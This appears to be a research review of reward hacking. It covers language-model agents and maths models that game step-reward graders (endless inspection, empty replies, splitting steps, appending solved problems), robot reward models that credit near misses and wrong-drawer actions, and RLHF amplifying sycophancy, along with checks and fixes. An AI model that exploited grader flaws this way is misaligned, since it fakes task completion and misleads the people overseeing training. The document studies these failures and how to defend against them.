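| Training | Average score | Score on the final edit | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
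| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| With a constant step reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| With a step reward that fades out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the constant step reward, the agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns before handing in any work. After update 30, its step reward continued to rise while its outcome reward fell. Inspecting the film is useful, and the agent did more of it under both step rewards, but it earned approval for inspecting whether or not it went on to finish a trailer.

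Unlike the dogs and robots that circled for praise, the trailer editor was not trained to add up future rewards. Zhao and colleagues credited each turn only with its own step reward, which is much like using a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone's short-sighted agents usually finished their task when trained this way, but the trailer editor often did not, perhaps because the judge approved of one more inspection even when it was time to stop.

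The step rewards did help with the final edit, which took the untrained model 87 turns on average. Over such a long run, an outcome reward gives every turn the same credit, although the judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns on this task as good and 36% as bad. On the three shorter tasks, the outcome reward alone did about as well as the fading step reward. Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the step reward after seeing where the constant version went wrong, so another task might need a trial run to find when to fade it.

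In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) traced such failures in mathematics to adding up step rewards. Their reward model gave high scores to steps in which the language model thought about how to approach a problem, and lower scores to attempts at solving it, which could contain errors. Under a summed reward, the language model learned to think without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the language model scored about 30% on a set of mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training.

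Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with the score of the worst step, so the model could no longer raise its reward by repeating safe steps or adding promising remarks. Learning became much more stable and reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the training steps that an outcome reward needed. But further reasoning steps could never raise the minimum score, so the model got no reward for continuing. After 270 training steps, it began to exploit the reward with replies such as "Thank you." or with empty replies. The researchers attribute this to the reward model, which scores each step without information about whether anything follows it.

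Adding final-answer checks for a tenth of the problems prevented this. Step rewards combined with these checks averaged 53.3% on five mathematics tests, compared with 49.3% for step rewards alone and 48.3% for final-answer checks alone. Nearly all of the difference came from one test.

The way a grader combines step scores can create a loophole. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, based 40% of the reward on the share of steps that were correct. The language model split simple operations into many small steps. With one wrong step out of four, the share is 75%. Splitting the correct steps until there are 20 steps in total raises the share to 95% and the reward by 0.08, though the mathematics is no better. When the researchers instead divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its entire solution into a single step.

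Their more successful reward depended only on the grader's verdict on the whole solution, which it gave after explaining whether each step was correct. A language model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained by checking final answers against the known solutions. The reward still needed strict format rules. Without them, the model appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the grader gave full marks for that problem.

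## Robot reward models that score a near miss as success

Graders of language models work from text, but a robot's reward model takes a video of the robot's attempt and an instruction, such as "put the corn in the pot", and returns a score. Some models judge whether the robot has succeeded, which gives a sparse reward when used alone. Others estimate what percentage of the task is complete at every moment, which guides the robot as reward shaping does.

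Both kinds can mistakenly score a near miss as success. A near miss is an outcome that looks almost like success but fails the task, such as corn lying beside the pot. If that scores as high as corn in the pot, the reward doesn't train the robot to distinguish the two.

### From pictures of success to percentages of progress

One early alternative to hand-written rewards was a classifier trained on pictures of success. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE; Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) required only these examples from the user. A robot can exploit the mistakes of a frozen classifier, as the Atari agents did with frozen reward models. VICE instead keeps training the classifier while the robot learns, using the states the robot visits as examples of failure, though it still needs new pictures for every new task.

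Later systems replaced the pictures with a sentence, such as "corn in the pot". They used CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to images and sentences that match. The reward is the similarity between the camera image and the sentence. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and describes several early ones of this type. One variant, RoboCLIP, measures the similarity between the robot's video and a demonstration.

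A similarity score is based on the whole image. An image of corn in the pot and an image of corn beside it show the same table, pot, gripper and corn, and differ only in a small patch. The two images will therefore get similar scores, even though only one shows success.

Models that predict progress have a related problem. They usually learn from recorded demonstrations, with elapsed time as the label. If engineers sample eight frames from a demonstration, the seventh gets a label of 7/8, or 0.875, and the last gets 1. These labels rise steadily toward the goal, like the value row in the corridor, and don't mark the last step as more important than the others.

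The training videos also contain few near misses. Unlike the Atari comparisons, where the goal itself was scarce, large collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations. They show the goal often but seldom show corn landing beside the pot. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a success classifier can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover.

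### Robometer and the corn beside the pot

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tried to make use of failed attempts. Robometer is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. It predicts the progress at each frame and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one follows the instruction better.

The training data include more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. It is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt has made at each moment, so the researchers mostly avoided estimating it. Instead, their software paired a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task and labelled the success as better. It also paired videos of different tasks, set a progress target of zero for the video that did not match the instruction, and played parts of successful videos backwards to imitate lost progress.

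To see what each ingredient added, the researchers trained versions of the model on data from LIBERO, a robot simulator, and tested them on tasks outside the training set.

| Training data | Correlation of score with time in successful videos | Agreement with the true ranking of attempts | Final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
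| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

With progress labels alone, failures ended only 0.11 below successes on a scale from 0 to 1. Correlation with time, a common check on progress models, barely reveals this flattening, since it was already 0.96 for the flattest model.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues then used the model to train a real robot arm. In their simplest set-up, the reward at each time step was the predicted progress minus 1. When the model's success output passed a threshold, the attempt ended with a positive reward of up to 1.

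Subtracting 1 removes the incentive to wait. If a robot holds a bowl just above the table, its predicted progress is 0.875. If the reward at each step were the progress itself, waiting there for all 240 steps of an attempt would earn 210, ignoring discounting, while finishing would earn about 1. With the subtraction, waiting loses 30 points and finishing still earns about 1. The remaining danger is a false detection of success, which ends the attempt and gives the same reward as a real success.

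The robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. It started with π0, a general-purpose robot policy that succeeded 20% of the time, and a second policy learned to steer π0 during about 40 minutes of practice. Success rose to 85% with rewards from Robometer and to 55% with rewards from RoboReward, a rival model that grades attempts from 1 to 5.

During this training, RoboReward produced 6 true positives and 45 false positives when judging success, while Robometer produced 18 true positives and no false positives. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the robot moved an object other than the bowl. The top grade counted as success, so the attempt ended early and the robot learned from a reward for the wrong action. Even so, the robot's success rate more than doubled.

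In the two-stage corn task, the robot had to put corn into a pot in the dish rack, then put the lid on. The original policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this near miss the top grade, which moved the robot on to the second stage. The robot lost between 1 and 2 points per step in the first stage and at most 1 point per step in the second, except at the final success. A near miss graded as a success therefore lowered the penalty per step as much as getting the corn into the pot did.

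After training on RoboReward's scores, the robot often dropped the corn in various parts of the rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer, the success rate reached 70%. The 45 false positives come from the bowl task, so they do not show how often RoboReward accepted misplaced corn.

Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so the difference in the bowl task, 17 successes against 11, could be chance. The difference in the corn task, 14 against 4, is much harder to explain by chance. RoboReward was also at some disadvantage, because its designers built it to grade whole attempts, while this experiment used its grades as a reward throughout each attempt.

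Robometer also makes mistakes. On 100 recorded attempts at seven other tasks, it flagged an average of 77% of the failures and accepted 70% of the successes. It compared well with the other methods tested, but a robot training on its scores could still find ways to fail that Robometer accepts as successes.

### Robots that start from random movements

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which robots began with random movements and had no demonstrations or success signal, only the reward model's scores. The test covered 40 tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, in four simulators and on a real robot.

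At each moment, the reward model SOLE-R1 reasons in writing about what has changed, whether the change helps and what remains to be done, then gives a progress score between −100 and 100. Its training data include 1.2 million examples of this reasoning. Some describe failures that the researchers created in simulation by inserting random actions into successful demonstrations. They could not do this with recordings of real robots, so they reversed parts of those videos instead.

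Robots trained with SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 of the 40 tasks. Robots trained with GPT-5 as the reward model reached that level on 7 tasks, and those trained with Gemini did so on 5. Reward models that score without reasoning, including Robometer and RoboReward, led to almost no success outside one simulator. In that simulator, Robometer, RoboReward and an older model called ReWiND led to success rates above 40% on four tasks.

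Robometer's poor result here is probably due largely to the robot's initial skill. The arm that learned to move the bowl already succeeded one time in five, so it quickly produced behaviour similar to the training videos, whereas a robot that moves at random spends most of its time in states that look nothing like a demonstration. Each team also tested its own model on tasks the team had chosen.

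SOLE-R1's reward at each step is the scaled progress score, not the change in progress. Schroeder and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping but found it unnecessary. Rewarding progress at every step is close to using value as reward. As in the three-state model, this is safe when the goal scores highest and the robot can stay there, for example when a drawer stays closed once the robot has closed it.

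#### Hacked rewards and weak rewards

To find out why training failed, the researchers compared the highest progress the reward model predicted for the trained robot on each task with the highest true reward the robot achieved. If the predicted progress was high and the true reward was low, the robot had hacked the learned reward. If both were low, the learned reward was too flat or noisy to learn from.

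Most failures with GPT-5 and Gemini were reward hacking, while most failures with SOLE-R1 came from weak rewards. When rewards were weak, robots hovered near an object or repeatedly tapped a handle while the predicted progress stayed low. SOLE-R1 usually scored these attempts correctly as unsuccessful, but its rewards gave the robots too little guidance to improve. These rewards resemble the accurate but flat ones that slowed the training of language models.

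The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not resolve an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
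| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

Three of these errors recur in all the models. A model may mistime the reward for a brief event, such as a latch opening, because the event changes only a few pixels or falls between two of the moments that the model scores. In Atari, rewards were mistimed because each label covered a whole clip. A model can also misjudge an object's state when the view is unclear, for example when the gripper hides whether it is holding anything. Finally, a model may give credit for a near miss, in which the gripper is at the handle or the object lines up with its container, but the robot has not completed the step.

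SOLE-R1 typically gave such near misses a moderate progress score rather than the full 100. A robot that hovers where the score is 50 earns half as much per step as it would by reaching the goal and staying there. The reward therefore still favours finishing, but the robot can only learn this by finishing at least once. GPT-5 and Gemini more often scored near misses as complete successes, for instance by treating a hidden object as lifted, so the robot could earn no more by finishing the task.

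When SOLE-R1 could not determine an object's state, it tended to give a low score, which made it harder to exploit. But a robot often has to pass through near misses on its way to success, and scoring these too low can keep it from getting any further. A useful reward has to score a near miss higher than an early failure but clearly lower than a success.

The 100 reviewed attempts were spread across all the models, so each column of percentages is based on few cases. Newer versions have also since replaced the GPT-5 and Gemini models used in the comparison.

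### A benchmark built from near misses

Liang, Lin and colleagues tested some of those newer models, along with many specialised ones. Their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, contains 1,117 videos of five kinds of real robot attempting 52 tasks, filmed by up to three cameras. Trained policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when a robot met a condition of the task and when that condition no longer held. The resulting reference score falls if, for example, the robot knocks over a shelf it has just filled.

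Most of these videos cannot show whether a model scores the task itself or only its usual signs, because motion, time and progress tend to occur together. The researchers therefore assembled four suites, each pairing cases that look alike in one respect but call for different judgments.

| Suite | What the cases have in common | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | The robot makes the right motion | Whether it had an effect, such as a switch flipping |
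| Constraints | The robot grasps, carries and releases something | Whether the object, destination and order match the instruction |
| Persistence and reversal | The robot achieves a condition | Whether the condition still holds |
| Visibility | The same attempt | Whether the camera shows the outcome |

The study covered 27 evaluators, including both specialised reward models and general-purpose models that answered questions about progress. One test used 34 failed attempts from the first two suites. It counted a failure as falsely credited if its final score reached the median score of completed attempts at the same task. A separate test on all the videos checked whether each evaluator's score rose and fell with the reference score from one second to the next.

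| Evaluator | Failed attempts falsely credited | Setbacks recognised | Predicted setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 6% | 24% | 74% |
| Robometer | 9% | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% | 27% | 28% |
| TOPReward | 56% | 50% | 11% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% | 29% | 12% |

About 10% of the scored changes were setbacks, so TOPReward's predictions of setbacks were hardly better than guesses. Flora-Rewarder rarely accepted a failed attempt at the end, but most of the setbacks it predicted along the way did not happen. There were only 34 failed attempts, so each one changes the first column by about 3 percentage points.

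#### Wrong baskets, fallen shelves and hidden outcomes

Moment-by-moment scoring was hardest when a robot violated a constraint. In one video, a robot released a product into the wrong basket, but Claude Opus 5.5's predicted progress kept rising to 100%. Across the benchmark, the reference score fell 54 times after a robot put something in the wrong place. General-purpose models recognised between 0% and 35% of these setbacks, depending on how the researchers posed the question, which was about as often as they predicted a setback anywhere. They did much better when a robot dropped something, probably because a drop looks less like progress than a neat placement in the wrong basket does.

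Evaluators responded more clearly when a robot undid something it had achieved. Robometer detected 55% of these losses, but VLAC-Cut detected only 15% and RoboReward none. When one robot knocked over a shelf of books, five of the nine evaluators shown for that video cut their scores to nearly zero, while two ended with higher scores than before. The evidence is thin, since all 66 scored losses came from seven attempts.

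The visibility suite compared the same attempts from better and worse camera angles. Hiding important evidence lowered the accuracy of 24 of 26 evaluators. None of the 26 had a way to report that the view was insufficient. In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. When the researchers asked the seven general-purpose models to compare consecutive moments in these videos, six still reported progress 55% to 99% of the time.

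#### Scores that follow the clock

Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that moment-by-moment scores follow the course of an attempt more closely than the state of the task. They examined 131 attempts in which the robot had a setback or did not finish. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score correlated better with elapsed time than with the task's true state in most of these attempts. The share of such attempts was 75% for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

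Training on demonstrations with elapsed time as the label would produce this pattern. The usual check on progress models can also favor models with this fault, because it measures how well their scores correlate with elapsed time in successful videos. A control that ignored the video and reported only the elapsed time had a perfect correlation, higher than any real evaluator's.

Final scores were more reliable. In tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. All of the 10% of attempts that Robometer scored highest were complete, compared with 47% of a random selection. Even for RoboReward, which detected the fewest setbacks, the figure was 93%.

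An engineer can therefore use some of these models to pick out good recordings but can't trust them as a reward. Picking recordings only requires that most successes score above most failures. A robot in training repeats whatever scores well, so a high-scoring failure that is rare in recorded videos can become its usual behaviour. The survey did not involve training robots, but CriticHack, a benchmark it cites, found that training against a frozen reward can increase both successes and wrong-object failures.

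### Which repairs have trained a robot

Two teams tested whether including failed attempts in a reward model's training data helps when the model is used to train robots. Both used failures made in simulation. With Robometer, simulated robots needed fewer attempts to learn to close a drawer and a microwave door when the reward model had learned from failures. Schroeder and colleagues removed the simulated failures from SOLE-R1's training data, leaving only successful demonstrations and reversed videos. Reward hacking increased substantially, and robots again earned credit for hovering near objects or lining them up. A reversed video shows the robot undoing a success, so it never includes a plausible attempt that ends in the wrong place.

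The evidence for training on real failures comes from recorded video. Adding a mixture of real and simulated failures to Robometer's full training set widened the average gap between the final scores of successes and failures from 0.24 to 0.32. VLAC-Cut was trained on robot videos with real setbacks and recoveries, and it balanced recognising setbacks and avoiding false alarms better than the other specialised single-camera models. Yet it scored half of the failed attempts in the first two suites as successes. Examples of dropped objects may not teach a model to recognise when an object is put in the wrong basket, so the kind of failure in the training data probably matters as much as the number.

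In principle, a separate success output solves the problem of labels that hardly distinguish the last frame from the one before it, because progress can rise smoothly while the success output stays near zero until the task is complete. Robometer used such an output in its real-robot training, but the comparison with RoboReward changed the whole reward model, so it doesn't isolate the output's contribution. Robometer tested removing the output only on recorded video, where the gap between successes and failures shrank from 0.32 to 0.27. That change measures how much learning to predict success improved the progress scores, not how well the output decides when a robot should stop.

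The survey tested extra camera views only on recorded video. They increased a combined accuracy score for rises and setbacks, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.07 to 0.10 for four versions of a model called Robo-Dopamine and by 0.05 for SOLE-R1. Part of Robo-Dopamine's gain may have arisen because the one-camera test fed the same image to all three of its inputs. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views as tiles in a single image, did not improve. For several models, changing which camera came first also changed the predictions, so more views do not guarantee a stable reward.

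Schroeder and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning before scoring by training robots with a version of SOLE-R1 that gave only the progress score. The robots learned less, and a larger share of their failures came from weak rewards. The scores stayed flat for long stretches and didn't reflect small but important changes, such as the gripper closing on an object. Reasoning seems to make the reward more informative, but it does not by itself prevent reward hacking, since robots also exploited GPT-5 and Gemini, which can reason.

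SOLE-R1 looks much less impressive on recorded video. It predicted a setback on 31% of the steps where the task advanced, and its final scores ranked attempts less accurately than Robometer's did. Yet it trained robots, starting from random movements, on many tasks where Robometer failed. This difference may be partly because the survey used longer real-world tasks, while Schroeder and colleagues used mostly simulated ones. A learning robot can also average out some random errors in its reward over many attempts, but it will learn to exploit a consistent error in its favour.

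## A robot rewarded for opening the wrong drawer

Engineers usually trust a robot's reward model if it scores recorded successes above recorded failures and the robot succeeds more often after training on it. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models that passed both checks, even though robots trained with them learned to open the wrong drawer.

The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot missed that target but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open. In most of the remaining failures, the robot made little progress of any kind. The simulator tracked every drawer's position, so these labels did not depend on a reward model.

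The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it for 5,040 attempts each. For some copies, the reward was Robometer's estimate, made at the end of each attempt, of the probability that the task was complete. For others, it was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

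| Reward | Runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 (6.8 to 13.6) | +10.9 (7.3 to 14.5) |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 (2.5 to 8.9) | +11.1 (7.7 to 14.5) |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 (1.2 to 10.6) | +11.6 (8.0 to 15.4) |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 (9.5 to 18.3) | +1.6 (−2.0 to 5.2) |

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more runs each of Robometer and the completion signal, for a total of eight each. All eight Robometer runs raised wrong-drawer failures by at least 7.4 points, while none of the completion runs raised them by more than 4.1. Such a complete separation between the two groups would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 times. All the runs used the same starting policy, cabinet and training method, so the reward caused the difference.

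The wrong-drawer count leaves out attempts in which the robot opened both drawers. When Luo and colleagues counted every attempt in which it pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm, the share rose by 15.7 percentage points under Robometer and 5.0 under the completion signal.

Another experiment used a different cabinet layout and a starting policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Five Robometer runs raised the policy's success rate by 8.4 points and its wrong-drawer failure rate by 3.8 points, while training with the completion signal again raised only success. The same test attempts were compared before and after Robometer training. Across the five runs, 302 attempts that had previously failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

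### The same policies on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues then ran policies from the first set, without further training, on a real robot arm in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and the two rows for trained policies each combine three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
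| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on the completion signal (interval 4.2 to 25.0). Each of the three Robometer runs had more wrong-drawer failures than any completion run. Robometer policies also succeeded more often, but that difference is less certain because its interval includes zero.

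### How 352 easy failures hid 72 hard ones

AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of a reward model's accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 attempts. But it fell to 0.539, hardly better than guessing, when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures.

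Each comparison pairs a success with either a wrong-drawer failure or another kind of failure, so the total is a weighted average:

total AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. The starting policy failed 424 times, 72 of those times by opening the wrong drawer, so λ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against the other 352 failures was 0.914. Its overall AUROC is therefore 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.850.

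The total would look respectable even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success. In the next table, the AUROC against other failures stays at 0.914 while the other values change.

| Ranking of successes and wrong-drawer failures | Total when 17% of failures are wrong-drawer | Total when 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| Successes always lower | 0.76 | 0.905 |
| As measured (0.539) | 0.85 | 0.910 |
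| Successes always higher | 0.93 | 0.915 |

If only 1% of failures involved the wrong drawer, the total would differ by 0.01 between the worst and best possible rankings. The Atari reward models had a similar problem, because their average penalty barely changed when they missed a rare goal entirely.

Robometer tended to score wrong-drawer failures higher than successes across 20,992 attempts by the policy that had already trained on learned rewards and the policies trained from it. Its AUROC was 0.372 for successes against wrong-drawer failures and 0.813 overall. Thirteen of the 16 attempts it scored highest were wrong-drawer failures.

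In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) reported evidence for checking average accuracy. In three simulated tasks, reward models with smaller errors on unseen attempts trained better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Their own 8-billion-parameter model, which Luo and colleagues used, had the smallest average error of 22 models on a benchmark of 2,831 robot videos. On the drawer task, however, it gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95 out of 1. The two results are compatible because training on RoboReward did raise the success rate, and average accuracy can predict success without predicting which failures will also increase.

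### Instructions that name another drawer

Both reward models had trained on mismatched videos and instructions. Robometer's training data paired instructions with videos of other tasks. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues took videos of successful attempts and used software to write new instructions that the videos satisfied only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might be paired with the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf.

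To test whether Robometer had learned to tell the drawers apart, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 attempts after changing only the instruction. With "pick up the cup", the average score fell to almost zero for every kind of attempt, so the instruction does affect the score. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, higher than the 0.602 for those that opened the top drawer. Robometer had learned to recognise that a robot was opening a drawer, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. RoboReward also scored opening the middle drawer slightly higher when the instruction named the top one.

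Luo and colleagues suggest adding training examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. These are harder to reject than videos of unrelated tasks, which usually show a different action or setting. The researchers did not retrain a reward model to test this.

### When an outcome becomes more common

The other check passed because training increased successes and wrong-drawer failures together. The reason follows from the exponential formula for training with a drift penalty, in which each behaviour's probability grows in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is its score. Adding up the probabilities of all attempts with the same outcome gives

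new share = old share × (average of exp(r/β) for that outcome) / (average of exp(r/β) for all attempts)

When β is large, training changes the policy only a little, and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The formula then simplifies to

new share ≈ old share × [1 + (outcome's average score − overall average score) / β]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average, even if success scores higher. The table applies this to the starting policy, whose attempts scored 0.32 on average, with β set to 2 for illustration.

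| Outcome | Share before | Average Robometer score | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 20.0% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 63.9% |

At first, training replaces the other failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, because both score highly. Successes score only slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, and that difference has little effect until most of the other failures are gone. If every attempt scored exactly the average for its outcome, stronger training would raise the share of wrong-drawer failures to about 37% before reducing it.

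Real attempts with the same outcome get different scores, and under strong optimisation the highest scores matter most. Luo and colleagues saw this in a more restricted experiment, where training could choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns that steered an otherwise frozen policy. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. This is the familiar form of reward hacking, and checking the success rate would have caught it.

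The restricted experiments also show that a reward model's accuracy at ranking successes above wrong-drawer failures is not enough to predict the effect of training. A model can rank every success above every wrong-drawer failure and still make both more common. Across the drawer runs with Robometer, the change in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the wrong-drawer score and the average score, but only 0.10 with the AUROC for successes against wrong-drawer failures.

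Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia had already derived the same condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), for language models that agree with a user's false belief. On 30% to 40% of the prompts they tested, reward models gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected the user. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Luo and colleagues tested the condition in full training runs and made most of their predictions in advance.

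### Predictions made before training

The main test used a different task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, was either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes largely reversed which one it stacked.

Because of this habit, a robot that stacked the decoy more often would stack the target less often. The scores for decoy stacks therefore had to be compared with the scores for target stacks, not with the overall average. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one position, here called the second, whichever of the two reddish cubes the robot used. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only if the decoy was always in that position and always nearly red. They settled on the prediction for each arrangement before its three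 training runs.

| Target's position | Decoy | Average score, wrong stack | Average score, right stack | Prediction | Wrong stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% to 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% to 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% to 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the two arrangements without an increase, success rose to 88% and 84%. Training on the true outcome eliminated wrong stacks in every arrangement, so the 69% came from Robometer's scores. The blue decoy mattered because Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube average scores of at most 0.17. The policy's preference for a position was much the same with either decoy, so training with both decoys taught it to prefer the target's position.

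Two of these predictions depended on the choice of comparison. In the last two rows, wrong stacks scored well above the overall averages of 0.34 and 0.30. An engineer applying the drawer rule would have expected wrong stacks to become more common, but they disappeared. Using the rule therefore requires knowing which behaviours the policy substitutes for one another. Luo and colleagues learned this by studying the policy's attempts.

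They turned the rule into a check that engineers can run before training. The engineer runs the starting policy once, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores it with the reward model. The reward fails the check if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. If no simulator is available, a person can label the attempts from video.

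The check was right in all nine main studies, although Luo and colleagues ran it after training in two of them. Robometer scored video of the starting policy's 120 trials on the physical robot. Its average score was 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials, so it would have failed the check on these trials too.

The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's attempts to match the gain in Robometer's score, they predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 points, but the failures rose by an average of 10.2 points across eight training runs. Reweighting can only change how often existing behaviours occur, while training can also create new ones.

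### Putting the other drawers back

Opening the wrong drawer gets a high score because the video shows a drawer opening. Luo and colleagues removed that evidence by re-rendering the images after each attempt. For each of the eight moments that Robometer scores, their software used the simulator's record to render a new image with the upper and lower drawers in their starting positions and the robot and middle drawer unchanged. Robometer then scored the new images with the same instruction.

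When the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed its arm moving in front of an unchanged cabinet. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes scored 0.61, only slightly less than before.

Three training runs on this re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, with an interval that includes zero. The simulator's completion signal gave similar results. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, three runs ended with no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the re-trained policies succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the originals.

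Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help. In stacking, runs that did this ended with 47 to 91 wrong stacks in 128 attempts. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, also failed on the drawer task. The starting policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but in 85 of those successes it also moved another drawer more than 1 mm. Training on the rule reduced successes to 25 in 512.

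Other remedies were weaker or more expensive:

- **Gentler training** only slowed the problem, because wrong-drawer failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point.
- **Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer"** from the score for the real instruction ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes.
- **A classifier trained on simulator labels** raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures, but someone had to supply the labels. For the drawer task, it used 384 labelled attempts.

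The re-rendered reward needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit a scene, and a list of the objects named in the instruction. Luo and colleagues trained all the policies for the physical robot in simulation, so they did not have to edit real video. An engineer training directly on a robot would need another way to produce the altered images.

The method also hides everything the robot does to objects the instruction doesn't name. If the robot opens the middle drawer and knocks over a vase, the software puts the vase back before Robometer scores the attempt. Some instructions also require the robot to move things they don't mention, such as a lid covering the pot where the corn should go. Putting the lid back would remove evidence of a correct step. The method also doesn't help with near misses on the right object, such as opening the middle drawer only halfway.

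### Failures too rare to appear in the first attempts

The check worked on failures that were already common. The starting policies opened the wrong drawer or stacked the wrong cube in 14% to 20% of attempts. A failure that never appears has no average score to compare.

If no such failure appears in 512 attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 0.6%. With 120 attempts, the limit is 2.5%. A failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts has a 60% chance of not appearing in 512. But a training run has 5,040 attempts, so the failure would appear about five times even if the policy never changed, and the reward could make it more likely each time it appeared.

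A rare failure grows slowly at first. Shapira and colleagues show that a behaviour's share initially changes in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its current share. This product is about 0.12 for the wrong drawer and 0.001 for the rarer failure. But stronger training can offset this. If the rare failure scores 0.5 higher than everything else, the exponential formula raises its share from 0.1% to about 13% at β = 0.1.

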